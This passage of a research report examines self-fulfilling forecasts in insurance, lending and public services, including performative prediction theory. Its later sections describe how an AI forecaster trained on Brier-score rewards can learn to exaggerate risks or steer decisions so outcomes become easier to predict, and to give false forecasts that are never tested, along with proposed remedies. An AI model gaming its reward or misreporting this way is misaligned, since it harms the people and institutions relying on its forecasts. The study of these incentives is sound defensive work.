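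Prices of less risky homes rose by around $4,000, so the scores shifted some demand from riskier homes to safer ones, as a lender with a fixed budget might move credit between towns. In a neighbourhood with both safe and dangerous streets, gains on the safer streets could offset some of the losses, but a town where every home has a high risk score has no safer homes to gain value.

The experiment was too short to show whether whole communities decline, and it tested the effect of publishing forecasts, not of insurers' decisions. It is still the cleanest evidence for one step in the self-fulfilling process, because a forecast alone changed buyers' behavior and home prices. Redfin has since shown flood scores to all its users, so nobody can repeat the same comparison there.

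### The storm and the town

An insurer's forecast cannot change the hazard, meaning the hurricane, flood or fire itself, but it can contribute to a community's decline.

Property values recovered unevenly after Australia's 2022 floods. Jergler reports that values in the flooded towns of Lismore, Mullumbimby and Ballina are still about 5% below their level before the floods. Coastal southeast Queensland also flooded, but it recovered within months and values there are now 31% higher than before. Cotality attributes the difference partly to stronger demand for housing in Queensland. A forecast based only on flood height could not have predicted both results.

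Storm damage depends partly on the wind and water, which an insurer cannot change, and partly on the condition of roofs, drains and sea walls, which its decisions can affect. If an insurer's withdrawal leaves owners unable to repair their houses, the next storm may damage each house more. But a high premium may persuade an owner to strengthen the roof, and if people move away, there will be fewer houses for the storm to destroy. An insurer's withdrawal can therefore make a forecast of the town's decline come true while making a forecast of its total storm damage too high.

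The links through the town's finances are the least certain. American local governments depend heavily on property taxes, so a lasting fall in house prices could leave less money for schools, fire crews and flood defences. *Mapping the Home Insurance Crisis* (2025), from the advocacy group Revolving Door Project, warns that insurance costs and foreclosures could undermine local tax bases, but it does not measure this effect. Officials can also raise the tax rate when values fall, at least for a while, and a state or national government may pay for flood defences.

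If those last links are real, a town with weaker defences would suffer more damage, and insurers would see the larger claims as proof that they had been right to leave. If the links are weak, the forecast can still lower house prices and push some owners into foreclosure, but it would not keep reinforcing itself.

### The case for letting insurers leave

Falling prices, counted so far as harm, may instead correct overpricing. If other policyholders or taxpayers bear part of the cost of living in a dangerous place, houses there sell for too much and builders put up more of them. Fairweather and colleagues cite an estimate that American property with a high flood risk is overvalued by around $200 billion. When prices adjust, current owners lose money, but later buyers pay less and fewer families end up living in dangerous places.

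Insurance that is too cheap can also hide the danger from lenders, as Parinitha Sastry explained in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton. *When Insurers Exit*, her study with Ishita Sen and Ana-Maria Tenekedjieva, identifies a class of fragile insurers that are smaller and less diversified than others, hold less capital and buy worse reinsurance. The insolvency rate in this class is 20%. When one of these companies fails after a disaster, its customers receive late or reduced payouts and become more likely to default on their mortgages.

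Lenders may nevertheless treat a fragile insurer's policy as adequate protection. The study finds that mispriced insurance and mortgages send too much credit to risky areas and expose taxpayers to large losses. Sastry wants Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored mortgage companies whose requirements most lenders follow, to screen insurers more carefully.

There is a serious objection to treating every insurer's withdrawal as the start of a harmful loop. A town that keeps its mortgages only because fragile insurers have moved in may have just postponed its credit crisis until after a hurricane, when residents can least afford it. More credit made the town in the earlier example safer because it needed the money for roads and schools, but here it can lead to more houses on a flood plain and a larger eventual loss.

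The argument works better for premiums than for non-renewals, because an owner can compare a higher premium with the cost of a stronger roof or of moving away, while a non-renewal notice gives her no price. Where insurers leave because regulators hold prices down, as seems to have happened in California, their departure is also a poor measure of the danger. According to NYU Stern's summary, limits on insurance prices may drive insurers out of high-risk markets. Someone who wants prices to reflect danger and someone who wants to keep a town insured could therefore both favour letting premiums rise.

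Even when insurers set premiums freely, they can charge more than the expected damage requires. The reinsurance costs that Keys and Mulder studied are a markup on top of expected losses. Some of that markup compensates investors for the chance of an enormous loss in a single year. But some of it may reflect a temporary shortage of capital, and reinsurance prices have often fallen once new investors arrived. If they fall again, home values may recover, though that would not help owners who had already sold at the lower price or lost their houses.

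A price fall much larger than the expected harm from flooding would be hard to defend as a correction. Fairweather and colleagues note that their extrapolated fall of $85,000 is close to the average American flood insurance claim of $66,000, but that claim is for a flood that has already happened. For a house with an even chance of one such flood in 30 years, the expected damage is about $33,000, and less if the buyer discounts the future. A fair discount could be larger than that, because some high-risk homes will flood more than once and a claim does not cover the misery of months in temporary housing.

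## How AI systems learn from the outcomes they caused

Local brokers helped grade the streets on the HOLC's maps, and rating-agency analysts decided when to downgrade Greece. A machine-learning model, by contrast, bases its forecasts on records of past cases, and its operators usually retrain it as new records come in. If its earlier forecasts influenced who got credit or help, some of the new records reflect the effects of those forecasts.

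### Where AI forecasts influence allocation

The Bank of England ran the survey *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) with the Financial Conduct Authority. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 firms that responded, including banks and insurers, were using AI. Of the 105 that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, which can carry out tasks as well as give advice, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% had agents approving customer outcomes or expected to have them within the coming year.

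A score can decide a loan without an agent, though. If a bank's software refuses every applicant whose forecast risk is above 10%, the forecast is in effect the decision. The 2024 edition of the survey asked about AI uses of every kind, of which 55% involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2024). Requiring human approval doesn't necessarily break the loop. A loan officer who follows the score 99 times in 100 leaves the feedback strength almost unchanged, so how often staff overrule the model matters more than whether they have to sign off.

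American regulators are still collecting basic facts about how banks use AI in lending. Two of them now ask banks in routine examinations to map that use and describe the human oversight, according to a Reuters report cited in *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026). Upstart, an online lender known for its AI credit model, depends on risk forecasts for its business. Several banks have been the official lenders for the loans it arranges, but in August 2026 Upstart said that its own national bank would become the main one, according to *Who loses when Upstart becomes its own lender?* (Pape, 2026).

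Home insurers use models of wildfire and flood risk to set premiums and choose which policies to renew. Not all of these models learn from data the way a credit model does, but an insurer that updates one with recent claims can have the same problems.

In public services, forecasts more often direct help towards people at risk. Many employment agencies estimate which newly registered job seekers will stay out of work for a long time. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) explains that these estimates, made by caseworkers or machine-learning models, determine who gets scarce places in job training. If the training works, the forecast tends to turn out wrong because the people it identified as at risk find work sooner.

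### Applicants who were refused

Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose predicted chance of default is above 10%. It has two groups of 1,000 applicants, and 8% of each group would default if they got a loan. Its model estimates the risk at 6% for the first group and 14% for the second. The lender accepts the first group, 80 people default, and retraining on their records raises the 6% estimate to 8%. The lender refuses the second group, so it gets no repayment records that could correct the 14% estimate. Retraining therefore corrects underestimates of risk but not overestimates that lead to refusals.

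*Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (Mishler and Dalmasso, 2022) describes a general difficulty: each person has one possible outcome for each decision, but the records can contain only the outcome of the decision actually made. For example, they can't show whether a refused applicant would have defaulted on the loan, or whether a defendant jailed before trial would have reoffended if released.

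Lenders can estimate how often refused applicants would have repaid by assuming that they would have repaid at the same rate as similar applicants who were accepted. This works only if the records include everything that influenced both the refusals and the risk. It also requires that some similar applicants received loans. If a lender refuses everyone whose predicted risk is above 10%, there are no accepted applicants above that cutoff to compare them with.

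### Outcomes that depend on the decision

Some outcomes are visible whatever the allocator decides. A town declines or recovers with or without its grant. The trouble then is that the recorded rate mixes two different rates:

recorded rate = share funded × rate with funding + share not funded × rate without it

Mishler and Dalmasso invented an example in which the outcome is whether a loan applicant becomes a homeowner. The first three columns of the table follow from their assumptions, and the formula gives the last column.

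| Applicants | Become owners without a loan | Become owners with a loan | Share given a loan | Recorded as becoming owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 30% | 81% | 30% | 45% |
| High income | 80% | 98% | 80% | 94% |

A model trained on these records would give a low-income applicant a 45% chance of becoming a homeowner, which is wrong whether or not she gets the loan. The records also show a 49-point gap between the two groups, which would have been about 17 points if lenders had approved everyone. The model attributes this gap to the applicants, although it is partly a result of how lenders treated them.

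A model that passes a fairness check in training can fail it later if decisions change the outcomes it predicts. Mishler and Dalmasso simulated a model whose predictions were equally reliable for two groups at training. Lenders in the simulation then approved more of the applicants in the poorer group whom the model had predicted would not become homeowners. More of those applicants became homeowners, so more of the negative predictions were wrong, and the model was no longer equally reliable for both groups.

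### Old decisions inside the data

A model's inputs can also contain the results of earlier allocations. Someone who was refused a first loan at 20 may have a short credit history at 30. If people with short histories default more often, a model will learn to score them as risky, and those scores will be partly right. But the model can't distinguish a person who never wanted credit from someone lenders turned away. The Peruvian borrowers described earlier had a similar problem, because banks could still see a bad rating that an exchange-rate movement had caused.

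American law requires lenders to tell refused applicants why they were refused. Peter Idziak, a lawyer quoted by Sexton, warns mortgage brokers that "The AI said so" is not an acceptable reason. But "your credit history is too short" would be acceptable and truthful even if an earlier refusal had kept the history short.

The Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC) drew neighbourhood maps in the 1930s, and some gaps in home ownership across its boundaries lasted until at least 2010. A model that learns from neighbourhood data could therefore pick up effects of those maps. Deleting the postcode may not help much if house values and the applicant's savings contain some of the same information.

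An area-wide score can also hide what people have done to reduce their risk. According to *Wildfire nonrenewals are a model problem, not a property problem* (Rosanes, 2026), most American insurers still price wildfire risk by territory, so a well-protected house often costs as much to insure as a neglected one. Research by an insurance industry institute found that an ember-resistant strip in the first five feet around a house halves its chance of catching fire. Owners who get no discount have less reason to clear that strip. If few do, the area's losses stay high and appear to justify its price. The criticism of territory pricing comes from Andrew Engler, whose company stands to gain if insurers assess houses individually, but a territory-wide price by definition ignores differences between neighbours.

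### What retraining converges to

*Performative Prediction* analyses retraining as a cycle. An institution puts a model into use, and people's circumstances or behaviour change in response, which changes the data. The institution then fits a new model to the changed data, choosing the settings that minimise average loss, a measure of prediction error. When it puts the new model into use, the data change again.

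A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data that its own use produces returns the same model. This happens when the model already has the smallest loss on that data of all the models the institution could choose.

Whether retraining reaches such a model depends on three quantities:

- Sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data move when the model's settings move by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues measure the movement by the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that one would have to shift the data points to turn the old data into the new.
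- Smoothness, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the data or the settings change. A high β means the slope can change quickly.
- Convexity, γ, is the least amount by which the slope rises for each unit the settings move. A high γ means the loss has a sharply defined minimum.

Now suppose the settings move by one unit. The data move by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most β × ε. Since the slope rises by at least γ per unit, the best settings move by at most β × ε / γ. If that is less than one, each retraining moves the model less than the one before, and the sequence converges on a single stable model. The condition for convergence is therefore

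ε < γ / β

With a sensitivity of 0.3, a convexity (γ) of 1 and a smoothness (β) of 2, each change in the model is at most 0.6 times the previous one. When the forecast is a single number and the loss is its squared error, γ and β are equal, and the condition simplifies to the earlier requirement that the feedback strength be below 1.

Perdomo and colleagues show that if any one of their assumptions fails, retraining never settles in some cases. A trigger, such as the cutoff for the town's grant, violates the limit on sensitivity. Retraining may still settle, as it did in that example, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

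Retraining can converge on a bad outcome, because the loss measures only prediction error, not how many people default or how many towns decline. The lender that settled on 10% had a stable model, but it had doubled the town's risk. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that, under somewhat stronger conditions, every stable model is close to the best possible one, where "best" means most accurate after people have responded. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) shows that a forecaster that accounts for its own influence can behave quite differently from one that just retrains. The next section explains why.

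The theorem also assumes that the institution learns from everyone the model affects. The lender that refused its second group of applicants gets no evidence from them, so its forecast of 14% stops changing too. An engineer who saw only the model's settings could not tell this from real convergence.

### An accurate forecast of failure

A forecast can be stable even when the result is very poor for the people it concerns. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2025) studies a group facing a shared danger, such as an epidemic. Each member can pay towards preventing it. Everyone is safe if enough members pay, but otherwise everyone may lose what they have. A forecaster announces who will pay, and the members believe it. Each member then pays only if the forecast implies that one more payment would bring the group up to the number needed. The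 forecaster then retrains to predict what the members just did.

Suppose a group has ten members and at least five must pay. If the first forecast is that seven will pay, each member thinks their own payment is unnecessary, so nobody pays. The next forecast is then that nobody will pay. One payment wouldn't be enough, so again nobody pays, and the forecast is correct from then on.

If the first forecast lists four payers, those four see only three others on the list and don't pay, while the remaining six all pay because each expects to make the fifth payment. The forecaster then predicts six payers, and after that nobody pays. Payments continue only if the first forecast lists exactly five people. If the first forecast is equally likely to list any number from zero to ten, the chance of ending with no payments is ten in eleven.

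The theorem covers groups of any size in which every member affects every other. Retraining settles within two steps, and the probability that it settles on nobody paying approaches 1 as the group grows. Góis and colleagues describe this as minimising welfare. More precisely, it is the worst stable outcome, because welfare would be lower still if four people paid in vain.

Other simulations used networks in which a few members have many connections. Larger networks tended to cycle between states instead of settling, and most of the time had too few people paying. In separate simulations with 20 members, neural networks trained for accuracy produced very little cooperation unless the required share of payers was only 20% or 30%. Neural networks trained to increase welfare did better, but their forecasts were less accurate.

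The result depends a lot on members stopping their payments as soon as others seem likely to pay enough. Owners on a declining street may do the opposite, since a new roof is a better investment when the neighbours are repairing theirs too. A forecast that everyone will repair could then be self-fulfilling. Góis and colleagues' forecaster also influences people by publishing its predictions, whereas a bank's score mostly affects them through how the bank allocates credit. Their game is therefore weak evidence about how often retraining harms borrowers, but it shows that a forecaster can be perfectly accurate even when a better and equally predictable outcome was available.

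### Changing people and learning about them

Forecasters usually fit a model to a sample and then apply it more widely. Rodemann and colleagues imagine that the German employment agency tries out a model in Bavaria before using it across the country. Some Bavarian job seekers get training because of the model and find work sooner. The Bavarian data then include people the agency has already helped, so they are a poorer guide to job seekers elsewhere.

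The paper proves an upper limit on how much worse the resulting model can be than the best one available. Part of the limit comes from sampling error and shrinks as the sample grows. Another part grows with the share of the sample whose data changed in response to the forecasts. With repeated retraining on the same sample, this part can grow exponentially if people respond strongly, but it levels off if they respond weakly. Rodemann and colleagues call this a trade-off between change and learning. For example, a job centre that helps more of its clients has a weaker guarantee on its forecasts for people it has not met.

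Records of 60,147 people in Germany who lost their jobs in 2012 illustrate the limit. Within 14 days, at least one recorded characteristic had changed for 1,816 of them, or 3%. The example treats these changes as responses to a model. With 95% confidence, the model's error in the wider population would exceed its error on the sample by no more than 0.30. Sampling accounted for 0.01 of this and the changes for 0.29. Always answering "50%" gives an error of 0.69 on the same scale, so 0.30 is a wide margin.

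The actual error could be much smaller, because the limit allows for the worst case, in which the forecasts are self-fulfilling in the sample but self-defeating in the wider population. The trade-off also isn't inevitable. An agency that gave out some training places by lottery would change people's outcomes while also learning what the training does.

Their practical advice conflicts with routine retraining. The tightest guarantee applies to the first model, which was fitted before anyone had responded to it. Later data are still useful for estimating how strongly people respond.

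### When allocators share a model

A borrower refused by one bank can normally try another. Suppose five banks use separate models, and each bank refuses 20% of reliable applicants. If their errors are unrelated, all five will refuse only about 3 of every 10,000 reliable applicants. If the banks share one model and one cutoff, all five will refuse the same 2,000.

Sharing a model also makes the error harder to discover. When banks use separate models, an applicant refused by one bank may repay a loan from another, and her credit record will then show that the first bank was wrong. When they share a model, no bank lends to her, so no such record exists.

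When one lender withholds credit from a town, other lenders can replace it. A shared model removes this protection because lenders with the same forecast withdraw at the same time. A single update from the model's supplier could start this in many towns at once, even if nothing in the towns had changed.

The British surveys suggest that reliance on suppliers is growing. DIGIT reports that outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly important in 2026, up from 35% in 2024. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), only 24% of firms said they understood such systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances. The news report also warns that one faulty update could affect many firms at once.

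Firms that rely on the same few suppliers can still make different forecasts. In the survey, three companies account for 79% of reported cloud and computing relationships, but that figure is more relevant to shared outages than to shared forecasts, since two banks can run quite different models in the same data centre. The figures for models and data are more relevant to forecasts. In 2024, the three largest suppliers made up 44% of the model providers that firms named and 33% of the data providers, according to Lewis Silkin. Even two banks that buy the same model can set different cutoffs.

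Counting lenders can overstate how many independent assessments a loan applicant gets. When several banks issued loans that Upstart's model had assessed, an applicant appeared to have several possible lenders but might have been assessed by the same model each time. Upstart's plan to move those loans to its own bank would reduce the number of lenders, but not necessarily the number of independent assessments.

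A shared model may also be better than the ones it replaces. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's top bank regulator, argues that AI can expand access to credit (Campbell, 2026, *Fed's Bowman*). Suppose the shared model wrongly refuses only 10% of reliable applicants instead of 20%. The average applicant is then better off, but the number of reliable applicants refused by every bank rises from 3 in 10,000 to 1,000. A regulator who looked only at average approval rates would miss this increase.

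### What has been measured in working systems

The British surveys measure how widely firms use AI and how much they depend on suppliers, but not whether firms with the same supplier refuse the same people or whether those refusals cause defaults. In April 2026 the Bank of England said a group it had set up with the Financial Conduct Authority was working on concentration among model suppliers and on the spread of AI into credit risk assessment.

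The evidence on retraining is mostly theoretical. Mishler and Dalmasso simulated applicants, and Góis and colleagues simulated players. Rodemann and colleagues used real employment records, but they call their exercise an illustration because a proper application would need records of past forecasts, which are usually unavailable.

Researchers have measured parts of the loop in simpler scoring systems. The studies of Peruvian ratings and American credit inquiries found that a worse score can reduce borrowing or increase default even when it contains no new information about the borrower. Neither study followed a model as it was retrained on the results. To do that, an allocator would have to store each forecast with the decision it influenced and the outcome. Many firms may not be checking even for simpler faults, since only about half of those in the full British survey reported ongoing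 monitoring of their AI systems.

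## What a forecaster rewarded for accuracy will predict

Retraining fits a model to outcomes that have already happened. A more capable forecaster could work out how people would respond to each possible forecast, then pick the one that would score best. The two methods can give different forecasts, and the second can lead to a worse outcome even if the score measures only accuracy.

### How the score works

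A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. If a forecaster gives a town a 30% chance of decline, its score is 0.49 if the town declines and 0.09 if it doesn't. If 30% is the true chance, the score averages 0.21. A forecast of 50% would score 0.25 whether or not the town declined.

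For a forecast p and a true probability q, the expected loss has two parts:

expected loss = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first part is the forecaster's error. The second is the event's unpredictability, which is highest (0.25) when q is 50% and zero when the event is certain or impossible. If the forecast can't affect q, the forecaster can reduce only the error, so the best report is q. A scoring rule with this property is called proper, or strictly proper if every other report does worse.

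If the forecast does change q, the forecaster can also lower its loss by making the event easier to predict. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, attribute the failure of ordinary scoring rules to this second way of lowering the loss.

### Two examples

Suppose either of two forecasts about a town would prove accurate. If the town's lender forecasts a 10% chance of decline, it lends freely and the chance is 10%. If it forecasts 95%, it withdraws and the chance is 95%. Both forecasts are honest, meaning that each matches the chance of decline that the lender expects after making it. The error is zero in both cases, but the unpredictability of the outcome is 0.09 for the first forecast and 0.0475 for the second, so a system that minimises its expected loss will forecast a 95% chance of decline.

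The score does not reward decline itself. If the better outcome had had a 2% risk, its loss would have been about 0.02, and the same system would have chosen it.

In the second example, the response curve is f(p) = 0.45 + 0.5p, so the only honest forecast is the fixed point, 90%. However, this forecast doesn't have the best score.

| Forecast | True risk | Error | Unpredictability | Expected loss |
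|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.09 |
| 95% | 92.5% | 0.0006 | 0.0694 | 0.07 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.05 |

Reporting 100% raises the true risk by five points and cuts the forecaster's loss by almost half. A small exaggeration reduces the loss because the error it adds grows with the square of its size, while the gain in predictability grows roughly in proportion. Similarly, a trader who holds many contracts that pay out if the town declines may gain by buying a few more at a small loss, if the purchase makes decline more likely.

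The same incentive can also help a town. In the earlier example, where f(p) = 0.05 + 0.5p and the honest forecast was 10%, the forecaster minimizes its loss by reporting 0%, which lowers the risk to 5%. With the Brier score, the incentive pushes forecasts away from 50%, so it is most dangerous for places that are already more likely than not to decline, or that have a second fixed point close to certain decline.

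### How far the best-scoring forecast can be from the truth

Perdomo and colleagues call a forecast performatively optimal if it has the lowest expected loss after accounting for its own effect on the outcome. In the table, only the 100% forecast is performatively optimal. The 90% forecast is stable, which means that no other forecast would have a lower expected loss if the risk stayed at 90%.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that changing to another strictly proper scoring rule does not generally remove the conflict. For any such rule and any honest forecast strictly between 0 and 100%, there is a response curve with a feedback strength below 1 on which a dishonest report scores better. They also show that, under fairly mild conditions, such an honest forecast has zero probability of being optimal for a smooth response curve drawn at random.

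They find limits on this inaccuracy. For a yes-or-no event and the Brier score, the gap between the optimal report and the true probability is at most half the feedback strength, or 25 percentage points when the strength is 0.5. At that strength, if a town's only honest forecast is 51%, the optimal report is 100%, which produces a true risk of 75.5% and a gap of 24.5 points. The limit for the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is less than half as large.

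The report can be further from the honest forecast than from the true probability, because the report changes the true probability. Under the Brier score, the limit on the distance between the report and the honest forecast is s/(2(1 − s)), where s is the feedback strength. This limit is 50 percentage points when s is 0.5. When s is above two-thirds, it exceeds 100 points and so excludes no possible report.

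In the bank-run example, the honest forecasts of 10% and 90% each have a loss of 0.09. On the same curve, a forecast of 100% makes a run 94.6% likely and has a loss of 0.054, the lowest of any forecast. A newspaper whose AI system minimised its Brier score would therefore tell readers that a run was certain.

For yes-or-no events, a specially designed scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small if the strength of the feedback has a known limit. Oesterheld and colleagues show that any such rule must reward accuracy enormously more at some probabilities than at others. They compare it to paying a human expert millions of dollars near 67% and a few cents near 50%. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small. Even the special rules favour some honest forecasts over others, so they would not stop a forecaster from choosing the 95% town.

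### Which training methods reward influence

A credit model trained only on old records can't raise its accuracy by influencing outcomes, because its forecasts can't change those records. Training on new outcomes can be equally safe if each update treats the outcome as fixed. A model trained this way would settle on the honest forecast, like the retrained models described earlier. In the second example, that forecast is 90%.

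Reinforcement learning can give a different result, because it tries various outputs and makes the better-rewarded ones more common. If the forecaster predicts 90% for some towns and 100% for others, and lenders act on both, the forecasts of 100% get a better average score. The system would then learn to exaggerate, even if no one intended it to.

Developers already train forecasters with reinforcement learning. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter language model whose reward is the negative of the Brier loss, and *AlphaBet* (2026) uses the same reward in its main experiments. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) reports that some systems learn from events that have already resolved, which no forecast can influence. Others forecast open questions and receive their reward later.

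*FutureWorld* (2026) is of the second kind, so its outcomes could in principle depend on its forecasts if people acted on them. But it scores several forecasts of each question against the same outcome, and its training method rewards each forecast relative to the others. Making the outcome easier to predict would improve all their scores equally, so none would gain an advantage. Whether reinforcement learning rewards influencing outcomes therefore depends on how forecasts are compared.

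Processes outside the training algorithm can also favor models that influence outcomes. If a bank tries ten models for a year and keeps the one with the lowest prediction loss, it may select a model that made borrowers more predictable. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists this kind of selection among four ways the problem could arise. Another is for a model to search possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score.

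A developer could not use historical data to tell whether a model has learned to report its beliefs or to minimise its loss. The two kinds of model behave identically on that data and differ only once their forecasts start to affect outcomes.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) proposes context swapping as a remedy for some selection effects. Developers train several models in parallel and keep moving them between copies of the environment. A lender could similarly rotate its models among regions. If one model made a region more predictable, another model would soon benefit. This works only if the regions don't affect one another.

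### Blocking the learning signal

Programmers can also make the training algorithm treat the outcome as a constant when it adjusts the forecast. This technique, called a stop-gradient, prevents the algorithm from following the forecast's effect on the world. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, a forum post on AI oracles (systems that only answer questions), show that honest forecasts are the only equilibria under this training. They also show that a prediction market's forecast is close to honest if each trader has little weight.

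The method doesn't determine which honest forecast the system will settle on. In the town with fixed points at 10% and 95%, the forecast would depend on where training started and how it proceeded. Treutlein and Hudson regard this as safer than letting the system choose a fixed point to improve its score, but training could still settle on the bad outcome of 95%. This could happen if the lender had already abandoned the town, because it would probably start with records of decline.

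*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) raises the same concern about more capable systems, noting that even a purely predictive AI might in effect choose among self-fulfilling prophecies. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a predictor on a fixed dataset, with no feedback from what happens after people use its forecasts, which removes the reward for influence. Separate code would handle any use of predicted consequences, applying explicit criteria that people could audit but would still have to write.

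*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) proposes taking the choice away from the predictor by having it report a range set by a fixed mathematical rule. In simple cases, one end of the range is the probability if the predictor gave no answer, and the other is the fixed point that repeated forecasting would reach from there. If the town's risk would be 20% without a forecast, and repeated forecasts would bring it down to 10%, the predictor would answer "10% to 20%".

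That range leaves out the possible forecast of 95%. Heitzig offers a variant that includes every honest forecast, but for this town it would have to run from 10% to at least 95%. A lender could tell from that range that its decision matters a great deal, but couldn't use it to choose what to do.

### Scoring only forecasts that nobody acted on

The oldest of these proposals, the "counterfactual oracle" that Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, avoids the choice among fixed points. Occasionally, at random, the software hides the oracle's answer from users, waits for the outcome, then automatically scores the answer and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time, users read the answer and the oracle gets no reward. Its best strategy is therefore to forecast what would happen if nobody read the forecast.

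One test used a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When investors could read a forecast, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6, and the only published forecast that would have come true was 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on forecasts hidden from investors but not on published ones.

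Whether this inaccuracy matters depends on what the forecast is for. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks usually want to use the predictions to stop them from coming true. For that purpose, they need a forecast of what would happen if nobody responded. Heitzig objects that someone who has read the forecast is no longer in the world it describes, which is a serious problem for anyone who needs to know what will actually happen.

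A lender also has to decide what to do when the software hides a forecast. Suppose the lender offers the standard interest rate in those cases. For the loan applicants in the report's opening example, the system would learn to forecast that 8% will default, which is the right figure for deciding whether to offer that rate. But it would not learn that 15% would default at the higher rate.

The method also fails if another forecaster supplies the hidden answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn users not to put the same question to a second oracle after the first one's answer is hidden. In a credit market, if one bank's forecast were hidden but its competitors kept using the same model, forecasts would still influence lending.

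### Competing forecasters

The forecaster could instead report both figures, 8% at the standard rate and 15% at the higher one. Boeken and colleagues show that such conditional forecasts have a correct answer that the forecast can't change, provided the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision. But the usual scoring rules still give the forecaster an incentive to misreport, because they check only the forecast for the decision that was made.

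An example adapted from earlier work by Othman and Sandholm applies to a ministry choosing between two programmes for a struggling town. The first gives the town a 50% chance of recovery and the second 25%. If the forecaster reports both figures honestly, the ministry picks the first programme and the forecaster's expected loss is 0.25. If the forecaster falsely reports 20% for the first programme, the ministry picks the second and the expected loss is only about 0.19. The false figure is never tested because the first programme never runs, so the forecaster's record shows no sign of dishonesty.

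One remedy is to score only the forecast's error and leave out the outcome's unpredictability. Separating the two takes several outcomes. Suppose the forecaster gives a 30% chance of decline to each of 100 similar towns under the same programme, and 40 decline. The squared gap between the forecast and the observed rate is 0.01. Subtracting 0.0024 to allow for chance leaves an estimated error of 0.0076. Boeken and colleagues prove that such a score rewards accurate forecasts for the decisions taken. It removes the forecaster's gain from steering the ministry, but it still doesn't penalise a false forecast for a programme the ministry never tries.

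Hudson's solution is to have two or more forecasters compete. Each reports a forecast for every possible decision. Once a decision is taken, each forecaster's score is the accuracy of its forecast for that decision minus the average accuracy of the others' forecasts for it. This makes the competition zero-sum. An easy-to-predict programme improves everyone's accuracy equally, so a forecaster gains nothing by steering the ministry towards it.

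Suppose one forecaster gives the first programme a 20% chance of success, while its rival honestly gives it 50%. In one version of Hudson's scheme, the ministry believes the more favourable forecast for each programme, so it picks the first. The dishonest forecaster then scores 0.09 worse than its rival, which is the square of its 30-point error. If the dishonest forecaster had exaggerated the second programme's chances to 60%, the ministry would have picked that programme, and the forecaster would have scored about 0.12 worse.

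Hudson proves that in every equilibrium of this scheme, the ministry makes the decision it would prefer if it knew the true probabilities, and the forecasts for that decision are honest. He also proves that among scoring rules that treat all outcomes, decisions and forecasters alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. Developers are therefore unlikely to create the right incentive by accident.

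Competition had the opposite effect in Manso's model of rating agencies, where it could leave only the worse outcome. Each agency in that model gives one forecast, which also helps set the firm's interest rate, so a pessimistic agency can make its rival wrong. If both agencies instead forecast the risk at each interest rate, a pessimistic agency could still affect which rate the firm paid, but it could not make an honest rival's forecast for that rate inaccurate.

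Hudson tested the scheme in a simulation with eight possible decisions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately let models learn from their influence on the decision. Without competition, they became very accurate about the decisions they steered users towards but less accurate about the others, and the users' results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, overall accuracy and the users' results both kept improving, and models that had already learned to steer users did so less.

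The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, which real forecasters do not. The scheme still worked in one version of the experiment where competing forecasts could disagree because they came from slightly different versions of the same model. This is encouraging, but that setup is very different from one in which banks have different data about the same town.

The list of decisions also has to be detailed enough. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for forecasts about restaurants but not about dishes, so the forecasts could still influence what he orders. If a bank asks only what will happen if it lends, the forecast can still affect the interest rate it charges, and therefore the chance of default.

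## How to measure whether a forecast is causing the decline

A forecasting model can do well on the two checks institutions usually run, calibration and discrimination, while causing some of the losses it predicts. Both checks compare the model's forecasts with what happened. Discrimination is how well the model ranks cases by risk, and the usual measure of it is the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen case that went badly as riskier than a randomly chosen case that went well, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

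### A harmful model with a good record

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, because of the side effects. It keeps the treatment for patients whom a model expects to live longest, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients it helps most.

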